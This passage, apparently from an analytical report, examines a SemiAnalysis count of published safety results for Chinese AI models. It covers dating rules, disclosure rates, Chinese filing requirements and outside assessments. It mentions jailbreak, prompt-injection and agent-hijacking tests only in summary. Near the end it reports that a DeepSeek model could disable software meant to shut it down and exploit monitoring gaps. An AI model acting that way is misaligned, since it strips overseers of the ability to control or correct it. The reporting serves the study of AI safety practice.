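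Zhipu's field trials are just as ambiguous. ChinaTechNews reports that the company worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms on "intensive red-teaming trials", which found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. More than 1,000 were medium or high risk, including flaws in Android, Windows and macOS. In AI safety, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to make it misbehave, but here the model seems to have attacked other people's software. The trials are good evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do, probably better than a benchmark, because the flaws were real and many had gone unnoticed for years. But they don't show whether the model would refuse to do the same work for a criminal.

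Zhipu also held back the model's weights at first and gave safety as the reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. A company that delays a release for safety has presumably formed some view of the risk. The delay may matter more to the public than a refusal score, but it isn't a finding, so it can't count as a safety result on its own.

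### Other borderline cases

Safety results can also measure how well a model detects harm in text it didn't write. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a set of classifiers, models that label text as safe or harmful so that a company can filter its chatbot's inputs and outputs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) states that one version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, got the best score on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. These figures come from the developer and concern a named model and harmful content, but a classifier doesn't produce the kind of answers that most safety tests examine.

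Excluding Qwen3Guard would be odd, since its whole purpose is to catch harmful text and the report covers tests of how well it does that. But Alibaba released it in three sizes, each in two versions, so one project could supply six results, almost a fifth of the 31. Those six results would not be evidence about the Qwen models that people talk to.

A refusal test that includes questions about weapons can also be mistaken for a test of dangerous capabilities. Moonshot's attacks on Kimi K2 covered cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons, but they tested whether the model would answer. A model can fail such a test by confidently giving instructions that don't work, so the result describes its behaviour, not its capability. If documents were sorted by subject alone, K2's report would look like a biological-risk assessment.

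A result counts only if the developer published it, which excludes work by outsiders, however thorough. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 covers the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, but it wouldn't count towards the 31 because the US government published it.

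## When results appeared relative to launch

A result counts towards the at-launch rate only if the developer published it on or before the day the model first appeared. Nine releases, or 1.1%, had such a result. SemiAnalysis had to date both the model and the result to calculate this rate, whereas the 3.6% figure doesn't depend on when a result came out.

Results can be as hard to date as models. A developer may publish the same paper in its code repository, on a preprint server and in a journal on three different days, or add a safety table to a model card months after launch. Hugging Face has a public edit history that shows when the table was added, but a company's own website usually has no such record.

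Whether a result counts as appearing at launch can depend on a single day. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, and the preprint of its technical report is dated the next day, yet SemiAnalysis counts V3 as having a result at launch. If the firm relied on that report, it either used the copy DeepSeek posted with the model or allowed a little leeway. Leeway seems sensible, since a one-day delay harms hardly anyone. But the numerator contains only nine results, so reclassifying one changes the rate by a ninth.

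### The late results and the missing six

Antipov reports that another 16 models got a safety result after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349, but doesn't name the model with the longest delay. The median implies that at least eight of these results came within six weeks. Together with the nine models that had results at launch, at least 17 of the 857 releases (2.0%) had a result within six weeks.

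These companies take roughly six weeks to write a technical report. Zhipu and Tsinghua published the GLM-130B paper about two months after the model. DeepSeek took a little over five weeks with its first general language models, as did Alibaba with Qwen2, and Moonshot took less than three weeks with Kimi K2. In each case the safety figures came out with the rest of the report. Much of the delay is therefore probably because developers release models first and write them up afterwards. A developer that works this way may well have had its refusal scores on launch day.

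The wait still matters to users because newer models soon replace old ones. 吕 (2026), in the Yicai news story *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. A safety result for GLM-5.2 that appeared 42 days after launch would have described Zhipu's newest model for less than three weeks. If the weights are public, a bad result also comes too late to stop people from copying the model.

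SemiAnalysis matched results to 31 releases, but the nine results at launch and 16 later ones add up to only 25. Neither Antipov nor China Economic Review explains the other six. Perhaps SemiAnalysis couldn't date some of the results it matched, such as figures on an undated web page. If so, it was right to leave them out of both groups, but it should have said so prominently.

If all six results of unknown timing were public at launch, the at-launch total would be 15, the rate would be 1.8%, and nearly half of the matched results would have been on time. If all six were late, the rate would stay at 1.1%, and fewer than a third of the matched results would have been on time. The median delay would then come from 22 results instead of 16 and could be noticeably shorter or longer than 42 days. Launch-day results are rare either way, but whether developers who do publish tend to publish promptly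 depends a good deal on the six.

### GLM-5.3 and its two launch dates

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls before the public release. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes the launch post, in which Zhipu acknowledged "clear dual-use risks" and said selected security partners would evaluate the model first. Zhipu released the weights after those two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

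Either date could be the model's first appearance. The partners had access from 14 August, and other people could use the model indirectly through OpenVuln, a service Zhipu launched that day that runs GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. SemiAnalysis also uses the 14 August announcement to date the model on InferenceX, another of its sites. InferenceX is separate from the release dataset, but this suggests the firm would choose 14 August there too.

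As with Ernie 4.5, the argument for the later date is that nobody could download the weights before then. The next table uses 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, as the weights' release date and shows how four hypothetical safety documents would be treated.

| Day the document came out | If the model dates from 14 August | If the model dates from 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | At launch | At launch, 14 days early |
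| 21 August | 7 days late | At launch, 7 days early |
| 28 August | 14 days late | At launch |
| 15 September | 32 days late | 18 days late |

The choice does not affect the figures that Zhipu published with its announcement. 吕's story appeared at 17:18 that day and already gave the model's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench and the number of vulnerabilities it had helped to find. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Zhipu opened a public ledger of those vulnerabilities alongside the announcement. SemiAnalysis probably credited this launch material, since Antipov singles out GLM-5.3 when describing the capability tests in launch documents.

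If so, SemiAnalysis credited an account of the model's cyber skills that acknowledged attackers could use them too. This is useful to know on launch day, but it came before the two weeks of evaluation that Zhipu itself thought necessary, so it can't have included the results of that evaluation. The press accounts of the launch also describe only cyber tests, not tests for biological risks or loss of control.

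The choice of date matters most for the partners' findings, because dating a staged release by its announcement penalises the more careful company. If Zhipu had published those findings with the weights, they would have been two weeks late by the August 14 date, even though nobody outside the trial could have downloaded the model before the findings were public. A company that skipped the trial and released the weights and a thinner report on the day of the announcement would have been on time.

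Dating every model by its public weights wouldn't work either, because some models never become available to everyone and so would have no launch date. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. It would be better to record both dates and give an at-launch rate for each.

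GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family, reached the public in the opposite order. People were already using it under the code name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before Zhipu confirmed its identity and released the weights. A safety result published with that confirmation would have been on time for the release under the official name, but late for everyone who had been using the model as Ox Alpha.

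### DeepSeek-R1 and its three documents

R1's release date is fairly clear, but it is harder to decide which document to count. DeepSeek released the model on 20 January 2025 with a paper that had no safety evaluation. DeepSeek did mention refusals in the paper, explaining that R1 did worse than V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge because it tended to refuse some of the questions after safety training. Without that training, R1 would have scored above 70%.

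This finding might count as an at-launch result under a literal reading of SemiAnalysis's criteria. But it concerns refusals of factual questions, and the number is a knowledge score, which doesn't show how often R1 refuses to help with a crime. Leaving the finding out seems right, even though the RewardBench score in V3's report is hardly closer to a safety test.

The version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published on 17 September 2025, 240 days after the model's release, included a proper safety evaluation. DeepSeek compared R1 with other companies' models on public safety benchmarks and tested it in many languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate system screened requests and answers.

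Peer review took up part of the 240 days, but it probably also improved the result, since the journal's referees had asked for more about safety. Before the paper appeared, DeepSeek updated R1 in May and replaced it in its own app with a newer model, V3.1, in August. The evaluation was therefore most useful to people still running the January weights.

The correct delay is 240 days, because the public could read the safety results in the journal from September. In January 2026 DeepSeek replaced the original preprint with a much longer version that included the safety evaluation. Someone who searched only preprints, where DeepSeek's technical reports usually appear, could easily mistake that revision for the first publication and record a delay of almost a year.

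Most of SemiAnalysis's figures would be the same with either date. R1 would count as one late result either way, and the median wouldn't change because both delays are far longer than 42 days. But the maximum depends on a single model, so a choice like this one can change it by months.

### Models released shortly before the cut-off

The list of releases ends on 15 September 2026. Results for a model released after 4 August had less than 42 days to appear, so a developer that published at the median pace would seem to have published nothing for it. If Zhipu had needed six weeks to write up its tests of GLM-5.3, for example, it would have missed the cut-off by ten days. A result as slow as the slowest in the data would have been counted only if the model came out by 1 October 2025.

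The median delay is probably an underestimate for the same reason. It includes only results that had already appeared, so it leaves out any that will appear 300 days after a spring 2026 launch.

Waiting longer could raise the total only slightly, because late results are so rare. Suppose 100 of the 857 releases came after 4 August, which is probably too many. At the rate for the whole list, those 100 would eventually get about two late results, or three if the unexplained six were all late. The total would rise from 31 to at most 34, and the disclosure rate from 3.6% to at most 4.0%. The increase would be larger if developers have recently become more willing to publish, but they would have to be far more willing to change the total much.

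It's also unclear whether SemiAnalysis stopped looking for results on 15 September. Both press accounts give that as the last date for releases, but neither gives an end date for the search. The report came out 23 days later, on 8 October. If the search continued until then, GLM-5.3 had 55 days for results to appear instead of 32, and only models released after 27 August had less time than the median delay. A replication would need the search's end date to determine whether a result published on 1 October, for example, should count.

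Unequal time since release can distort comparisons between years more than the total. Results for models from 2023 have had about three years to appear, while results for some from 2026 have had only a few days, so the disclosure rate could be lower for 2026 even if developers' habits hadn't changed. A fair comparison would count only results that appeared within a fixed period after release, perhaps 90 days, and exclude models released more recently than that. The at-launch rate mostly avoids this problem, since a model released on 14 September had either met the condition or missed it by the 15th.

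## How the counting choices move the 3.6% figure

The disclosure rate is the number of releases with a matched safety result divided by the number of releases on the list. SemiAnalysis got 31/857, or 3.6%. One more match would add about 0.12 percentage points, so a single borderline document hardly changes the figure. A change to a counting rule can matter more because it can affect dozens of releases at once.

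SemiAnalysis published the rate in the first row of this table. The others are recalculations from its counts, each with one choice changed.

| Choice | Fraction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 31/857 | 3.6% |
| Also accept claims of testing without figures | 41/857 | 4.8% |
| Accept those claims and also press or investor accounts | 44/857 | 5.1% |
| Leave out Alibaba | 24/619 | 3.9% |
| Count only product models | at most 31/741 | at most 4.2% |
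| Reject the doubtful result for DeepSeek-V3 | 30/857 | 3.5% |

Even the most generous of these rules leaves about 19 in 20 releases without a result. That rule is also hard to defend, because it would give a developer credit for telling a journalist that it had tested a model.

The rate for product models is uncertain because some of the 31 results may belong to research models. If four do, the product rate is 27/741, which is still 3.6%. If ten do, the product rate is 2.8% and the research rate is 8.6%. A higher rate for research models wouldn't be very surprising, because they usually come with a paper, and developers publish many of their safety results in papers.

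One could also leave out models that the usual tests don't suit, such as base models and the Qwen3 search models. If the list included 200 of these and none had a safety result, the rate would be 31/657, or 4.7%. This correction seems fairer than dropping research models.

Stricter rules about the type of test lower the rate. The at-launch rate is 4/857, or 0.5%, if only tests of behavioural safety count, and at most 3/857, or 0.4%, if only tests of cyber or biological capabilities count.

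### Merging variants into families

Suppose a developer releases a model family in four sizes, each as a base model and a chat model, and later adds two dated snapshots of each chat model, for 16 entries in total. It publishes only one safety result, a jailbreak test of the largest chat model. The family's disclosure rate is 1/16, or 6.3%, if every variant counts separately, and 100% if the family counts as one release.

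Merging that one family would shrink the list from 857 entries to 842 and raise the overall rate only from 3.6% to 3.7% (31/842). With the same 31 results, the rate would reach 10% only if merging removed 547 entries, almost two thirds of the total, leaving 310.

A list that short is quite possible, since it would need an average of fewer than three entries per family, and Qwen3 alone has at least 14. But merging variants would probably also reduce the number of results below 31, because two tested variants of one family would count as one documented release. If the 31 results came from 20 families, the rate on a list of 310 would be 20/310, or 6.5%.

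Merging can also lower the rate. If the invented family had two tested variants instead of one, merging its 16 entries would remove 15 entries and one result, leaving 30/842, slightly below the original 3.6%. Merging lowers the rate when the number of results it removes is more than 3.6% of the number of entries it removes. The drop would be larger if SemiAnalysis had credited all six Qwen3Guard classifiers. Merging them would remove five results and five entries, lowering the rate to 26/852, or 3.1%.

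One could instead keep all 857 entries and count a result for one variant as a result for its whole family. This can raise the rate much more, since it adds results without removing any releases. The five technical reports from GLM-130B to Kimi K2 would cover 19 entries instead of five. If all five tested models are among the 31, the extra 14 entries would bring the rate to 45/857, or 5.3%. If all 31 results came from different families and each covered 3.8 entries, the average for those five reports, about 118 entries would have results, and the rate would be 13.7%.

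SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have credited the whole Qwen2 family with the safety results in its technical report. It matched only seven results to Alibaba, and crediting the whole family would have produced ten if base models have their own entries. If they don't, the family would account for five of the seven, leaving two for Alibaba's other releases. SemiAnalysis may have missed the Qwen2 report, but the simpler explanation is that it credited only the model Alibaba tested.

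Sharing credit between related models is a problem because they can behave very differently. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports jailbreak tests by Holistic AI, an AI governance company, on two of Alibaba's 32B models. Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct resisted 84% of the attacks, while QwQ-32B resisted only 32%. On another of Holistic AI's measures, the two scored 94% and 87%, so a reader who saw only that measure could easily have assumed that one model's results applied to both.

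These two models come from different generations and had different training, so they aren't strictly one family. Two sizes with the same training would probably be more alike. But a rule for sharing credit must have some boundary, and "Qwen models of about the same size" would be too loose.

### Results the search may have missed

Missed documents could change the rate more than most of the counting rules could. SemiAnalysis matched 31 releases to a safety result and found nothing for 813, so if it missed results for even a small share of the 813, the number of matches would rise considerably.

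| Share of the 813 with a result the search missed | Extra results | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.6% |
| 2% | about 16 | 5.5% |
| 5% | about 41 | 8.4% |

Even if the search was 98% reliable on these 813 releases, it missed about a third of all the results it could have found. The rate would pass 10% only if the search had missed results for at least 55 of the 813, or 6.8%. If it missed results for 5% of them, also counting the 13 releases with unsupported claims or press accounts would bring the rate to 85/857, or 9.9%.

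It's hard to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth. A search could easily miss a result under an unexpected heading, like the toxicity test in the GLM-130B paper. But safety sections in the main technical reports are easy to find, and the companies have an interest in pointing out anything SemiAnalysis overlooked. A miss rate of 1% or 2% seems plausible, but at 5% SemiAnalysis would have overlooked more results than it found.

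If SemiAnalysis missed a release's safety results, it put that release in the wrong class, which is a classification error. Sampling error occurs when a sample differs by chance from the larger group it was drawn from, as when a thousand people in a poll differ from voters as a whole. Antipov calls the 857 releases a sample, but SemiAnalysis seems to have tried to list every release by the nine companies, in which case there is no larger group for them to represent.

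A poll's margin of error would be misleading for the 3.6% figure because it measures the error from random sampling, and the 857 releases were not a random sample. For 31 out of 857, the standard formula gives a range of roughly 2.5% to 5%. That range also allows for errors in both directions, whereas a missed document can only make the published rate too low. Wrongly accepted results make the rate too high, but at most 31 results could have been wrongly accepted.

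A bigger list wouldn't fix the problem either. A searcher who never opens appendices will miss the results in them however many models are listed, whereas sampling error shrinks as a sample grows. Such mistakes also tend to come in groups. If a company published its safety results only on a Chinese-language page that SemiAnalysis didn't check, the search would miss all of that company's results.

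Researchers could estimate the miss rate by choosing 100 of the 813 releases at random and searching thoroughly for each one's safety results in Chinese and English. Finding results for two of them would suggest a miss rate of about 2%, subject to sampling error. If they found none, the miss rate would probably be below 3%, which would put the disclosure rate below about 6.5%.

### Large companies and start-ups

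SemiAnalysis matched 11 results to the four large internet companies and 20 to the five start-ups. The rates in this table are recalculated from its counts.

| Developer | Matched results | Releases | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 7 | 238 | 2.9% |
| Baidu | 1 | 49 | 2.0% |
| ByteDance | 2 | 120 | 1.7% |
| Tencent | 1 | 133 | 0.8% |
| **Four large companies** | **11** | **540** | **2.0%** |
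| **Five start-ups** | **20** | **317** | **6.3%** |

The start-ups' rate is about three times the large companies', partly because the start-ups released only 317 models while the large companies released 540. But the start-ups also have nearly twice as many results, despite having far fewer employees. If the large companies had released only 317 models and still had 11 results, their rate would be 3.5%, well below the start-ups' 6.3%. So Alibaba's habit of releasing everything in many sizes explains only part of the gap.

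The start-ups may publish safety results more often because they sell their models mainly on technical merit and write long reports to prove it. The safety results for DeepSeek's first general language models and Kimi K2 appeared in such reports. Tencent and ByteDance can put a model into an app that millions of people already use, and those people are unlikely to ask for a technical report.

The group figure may hide large differences among the start-ups. If each had about 63 releases and one accounted for 12 of the 20 results, the other four would have eight results among 254 releases, or 3.1%, hardly better than Alibaba's rate.

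The rates for individual large companies are also sensitive to small changes. A second result would double Baidu's rate to 4.1% and put it ahead of Alibaba. If SemiAnalysis listed the ten Ernie 4.5 variants separately, merging them into one entry would raise Baidu's rate from 2.0% to 2.5% with no new results. Tencent's ranking is a little less sensitive, since it would need three more results to reach Alibaba's rate.

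Leaving out Alibaba, which has by far the longest list of releases, raises the overall rate only to 3.9%. Leaving out ByteDance, which has half as many releases, has about the same effect. Leaving out Tencent raises the rate more, to 30/724, or 4.1%, because Tencent has 133 releases and only one result. The rate stays between 3.7% and 4.1% whichever of the four we leave out.

### Reasoning models

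Antipov reports that 93% of reasoning models have no published results, while 826 of all 857 releases, or 96.4%, have no matched result. If "no published results" means the same as "no matched result", 7% of reasoning models have a result, compared with 3.6% of all releases, which makes reasoning models almost twice as likely to have one.

If the 93% is instead the share of reasoning models for which SemiAnalysis found no disclosure of any kind, their advantage is smaller. 7% of reasoning models would have some kind of disclosure, compared with 5.1% of all releases.

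Because the overall figure includes the reasoning models, they would differ more from the other models than from the overall figure. For example, if 200 of the 857 models were reasoning models and 14 of them had results, their rate would be 7%. The remaining 17 results would belong to the other 657 models, a rate of 2.6%. The comparison would be unreliable if the group of reasoning models were much smaller. Three results among 43 reasoning models would also make 7%, but losing one would lower the rate to 4.7%.

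The rate for reasoning models also depends on which models SemiAnalysis put in that group. The eight Qwen3 models from April 2025 could either reason first or answer directly. A definition that includes any model able to reason would count all eight, but a narrower one might count only models that always reason. If Alibaba published no safety results for those eight, including them would lower the rate.

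Timing could also explain part of the difference. Chinese developers began releasing reasoning models in large numbers only around the end of 2024, while the full list goes back to 2021. If documentation has improved over time, reasoning models would look better than average simply because they are newer. It would be fairer to compare them with other models released in the same months.

The 93% figure doesn't show that developers neglect reasoning models compared with their other releases. It still isn't a good figure, and Antipov's concern makes sense because a reader may reasonably expect more testing of the models that are improving fastest.

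### Weighting releases by importance

The published rate gives DeepSeek-R1 the same weight as a tiny Qwen variant that hardly anyone runs. An alternative is to weight each release by use, measured for example by downloads. The weighted rate would then be the total downloads of releases with a safety result divided by the total downloads of all 857 releases.

A few popular models would dominate that rate. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of American specialists' visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, reports 85 million downloads of DeepSeek-R1 7B on Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The 7B is one of the small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so under a strict rule, the safety results for R1 in *Nature* would not count for the 7B.

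If the other 856 releases averaged 100,000 downloads each and all 31 results were for those releases, the rate weighted by downloads would be 1.8%. If DeepSeek then published one safety table for the 7B model, the rate would rise to 52%. A rate that depends so heavily on one model is a poor measure of developers' habits, though it may be useful for judging what users can find out.

The problem of families also affects download figures, because Ollama shows one total for all the sizes it offers under a name. The 85 million downloads may therefore include other R1 models. A researcher would have to guess how to divide the downloads, and assigning even a tenth to the full R1, which has a safety result, would change the weighted rate considerably.

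Downloads are also a poor guide to how much work people do with a model. In the SemiAnalysis article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they usefully contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that people pay Anthropic for. Weighting by paid work would give less weight to R1 and more to GLM-5.3, which probably had a safety result at launch.

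People don't download the models they use through an app, so one could count the tokens those models process and generate instead. Huxiu gives an estimate of 9,000 trillion tokens for February 2026 in a passage about Chinese services such as Doubao. A token-weighted rate would therefore depend heavily on whether ByteDance's two matched results belong to the models that run Doubao now or to models the company has since replaced.

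Small models can matter more than their size suggests, which is a reason not to ignore the many small Qwen variants. Stanford HAI notes that developers around the world widely use Qwen models. A developer who builds a children's learning app on a 4B model would want to know how often it produces harmful text, even though hackers could do little damage with it.

Weighting by capability makes more sense for misuse by hackers. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model when it came out, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Zhipu had published no cyber benchmark results for it. In a rate weighted by cyber ability and limited to cyber tests, GLM-5.2 would add a lot to the denominator and nothing to the numerator.

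But capability is hard to measure over almost six years. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one set of benchmarks for all historical models, because "Every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Nearly every model from 2022 would score close to zero on a hard test from 2026, and the best recent models would all get about the same score on an easy test from 2022. One would have to compare each model with others from the same period.

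A simpler approach is to count only flagships, meaning each company's most capable general model at a given time. This would probably raise the rate well above 3.6%, because developers tend to test their largest models. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, DeepSeek's 67B chat model and the instruction-following version of Kimi K2 fit that pattern.

If 100 of the 857 releases were flagships and 25 of the 31 results belonged to them, the flagship rate would be 25% and the rate for everything else would be 6/757, or 0.8%. The published 3.6% would then be an average of two very different rates. But even if all 31 results belonged to flagships, 69 of the 100 flagships would have none.

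A flagship rate would depend less on how many sizes a company offers, and it would bear more directly on SemiAnalysis's argument about frontier models. Choosing the flagship would still require some judgement. In late 2025, for example, Alibaba offered both the closed Qwen3-Max and the 235B model, whose weights anyone could download. Qwen3-Max was more capable, but Alibaba could withdraw it if a danger came to light, which it couldn't do with downloaded copies of the 235B model.

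The type of test would matter more than the choice of models. A flagship with one toxicity score would count as documented under the criteria SemiAnalysis used for the 31 releases. If counting as documented required public tests for cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control, the rate would be zero, according to SemiAnalysis.

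## Safety testing that the count does not register

SemiAnalysis looked only for results that developers had published themselves, so a thoroughly tested model can still be among the 813 releases with no disclosure. China Economic Review notes that companies could have tested in private. Some almost certainly did, since Chinese rules require safety tests before a company opens a chatbot to the public. Chinese institutions also test models, often without naming the models, and foreign governments and rival companies publish their own tests.

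### What a provider must test and file

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers nearly any public chatbot, the provider must assess its security and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The process goes roughly like this:

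1. The provider checks its training data, drops sources with too much illegal content and inspects a sample of the rest.
2. It writes banks of test questions, puts them to the model and scores the answers.
3. It sends the CAC's provincial office a report on the assessment, along with the question banks, a list of blocked keywords, the rules its data labellers followed and its user agreement.
4. The provincial office reviews the file, puts questions of its own to the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing.
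5. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list, and the provider can launch.

The provider also files a description of its algorithm in a separate registry. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model normally just registers the app with the provincial office.

The question banks and pass marks come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they review filings. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing copyright, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical advice.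 The next table gives its main thresholds.

| What the provider checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, inspected by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |

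The questions that a model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without these questions, a provider could pass by training its chatbot to refuse anything that sounded political.

A pass is hard to interpret without seeing the questions. Each provider writes its own question bank, so 95% refusal rates at Baidu and Tencent could reflect tests of very different difficulty. The provincial office's questions offer some protection against an easy bank, but the public doesn't see those either.

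Still, these tests produce the kind of figure SemiAnalysis was looking for. A provider that has completed a filing has a rate of acceptable answers and a refusal rate, and it could meet the criteria by putting either in the model card. So for the models behind the big Chinese chatbots, a missing result mostly means that the company chose not to publish one.

It's much less clear how many of the 857 releases went through this process. Filing applies to a service, so Alibaba can run a chatbot on one Qwen model without filing all the sizes it has posted. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company that only posts weights for programmers to download can therefore argue that it has nothing to file. Base models and small variants, which make up a good part of the list, are the least likely to have gone through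 filing.

### No required test of dangerous capabilities

SemiAnalysis objects that none of the Chinese rules requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the list of 31 risks supports this objection. A provider might well include a question about making a bomb, because the list covers terrorism. But the test would score only the model's answer or refusal, so it would be a behavioural test.

TC260-003 advised providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to models that could be used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It set no test, question bank or pass mark for these risks, although it did set a minimum of 10,000 keywords for providers to block.

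Zhang Linghan, a professor who heads an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has described the same gap. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarises an interview in which Zhang said that China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Companies could therefore tell officials privately about a dangerous model, but a company that never evaluated its model would have little to report.

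### What the authorities publish

The public can see a register of services but not their scores. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes the resulting dataset as a record of who is building what, where and when. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* points to an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium that covered 3,739 generative AI tools in the algorithm registry. Few countries have anything similar. But an entry shows only that the provider completed a filing, so a reader cannot learn from it how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

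Inspections after launch are no more informative about particular models. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau announced in December that police had inspected registered AI models and services across the country during the year. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services lacked the required cybersecurity protections. The bureau didn't say how many companies were inspected or name any of them, so customers can't tell whether any of the nine developers were among them.

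### Chinese benchmarks and the models they don't name

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated think tank, runs the best-known Chinese safety benchmark with an industry alliance. CAICT published the first results in April 2024. That round was fairly broad and included questions about whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. Those questions are closer to Western worries about loss of control than anything in the filing rules.

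CAICT then published new results every quarter. For the last quarter of 2024 it tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images, using attacks such as prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. The update for early 2025, published that May, covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In ChinAI, Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but he later withdrew that judgement after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed.

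Those tests date from July 2025 and covered 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT sorted the models by risk.

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

All 15 come from companies on SemiAnalysis's list, and 11 were rated medium or high risk. But ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a programmer choosing a coding model can't tell which two to avoid. Even if SemiAnalysis had accepted tests by outsiders, it couldn't have matched ratings like these to releases. If the models had been named, the ratings would have raised the disclosure rate to 5.4% at most (46/857).

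CAICT occasionally names a model it has tested. In a joint test with Ant Group, it reported that 6% of the full-size DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes strayed into sensitive categories. It did not name the model in a more alarming result. Under attacks designed to elicit harmful content, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced such content at a rate that had risen by 200%.

The 2026 round may be more open. CAICT invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publicise results. The tests include the safety of coding models, smartphones with built-in AI, and the platforms companies use to develop large models. But participation is voluntary, so a company with a weak model can stay away. If CAICT publishes only the certificates, customers will learn who passed but not by how much.

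Other Chinese benchmarks have fared worse. SuperCLUE-Safety, which a benchmarking group launched in September 2023, last added models in January 2024. When ChinAI checked in mid-2025, Flames, a test of models' values from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not been updated since December 2023. Developers can still run some of these tests themselves without anyone outside knowing.

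Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts in July for a new official benchmark. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks in five categories. The filing rules also list 31 risks in five categories, so the centre has probably borrowed their list. If so, the benchmark would make providers' scores easier to compare but would again leave out dangerous capabilities.

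Researchers in China do study those capabilities. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* describes a roughly 100-page assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which reached conclusions much like those of Western researchers. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group more recently tested DeepSeek's latest model and found that its safety controls were stronger than those of earlier versions, but that it could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Both projects examined the kind of risk that SemiAnalysis says Chinese developers neglect in public.

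### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed outside assessment of a recent Chinese model. It covers four areas and, for each, notes what Zhipu had reported about the model.

| Area | CAISI's finding | Zhipu's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | About level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 |
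| Cyber capability | About level with Opus 4.6 | None |
| Agent security | No successful hijacking by publicly known attacks | None |
| Safeguards | Mixed | None |

CAISI's version of ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That is well behind the strongest American models, but GLM-5.2's weights were public, unlike theirs.

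GLM-5.2 did well on agent security. After the publicly known attacks failed, CAISI used an automated system that kept generating new ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American models.

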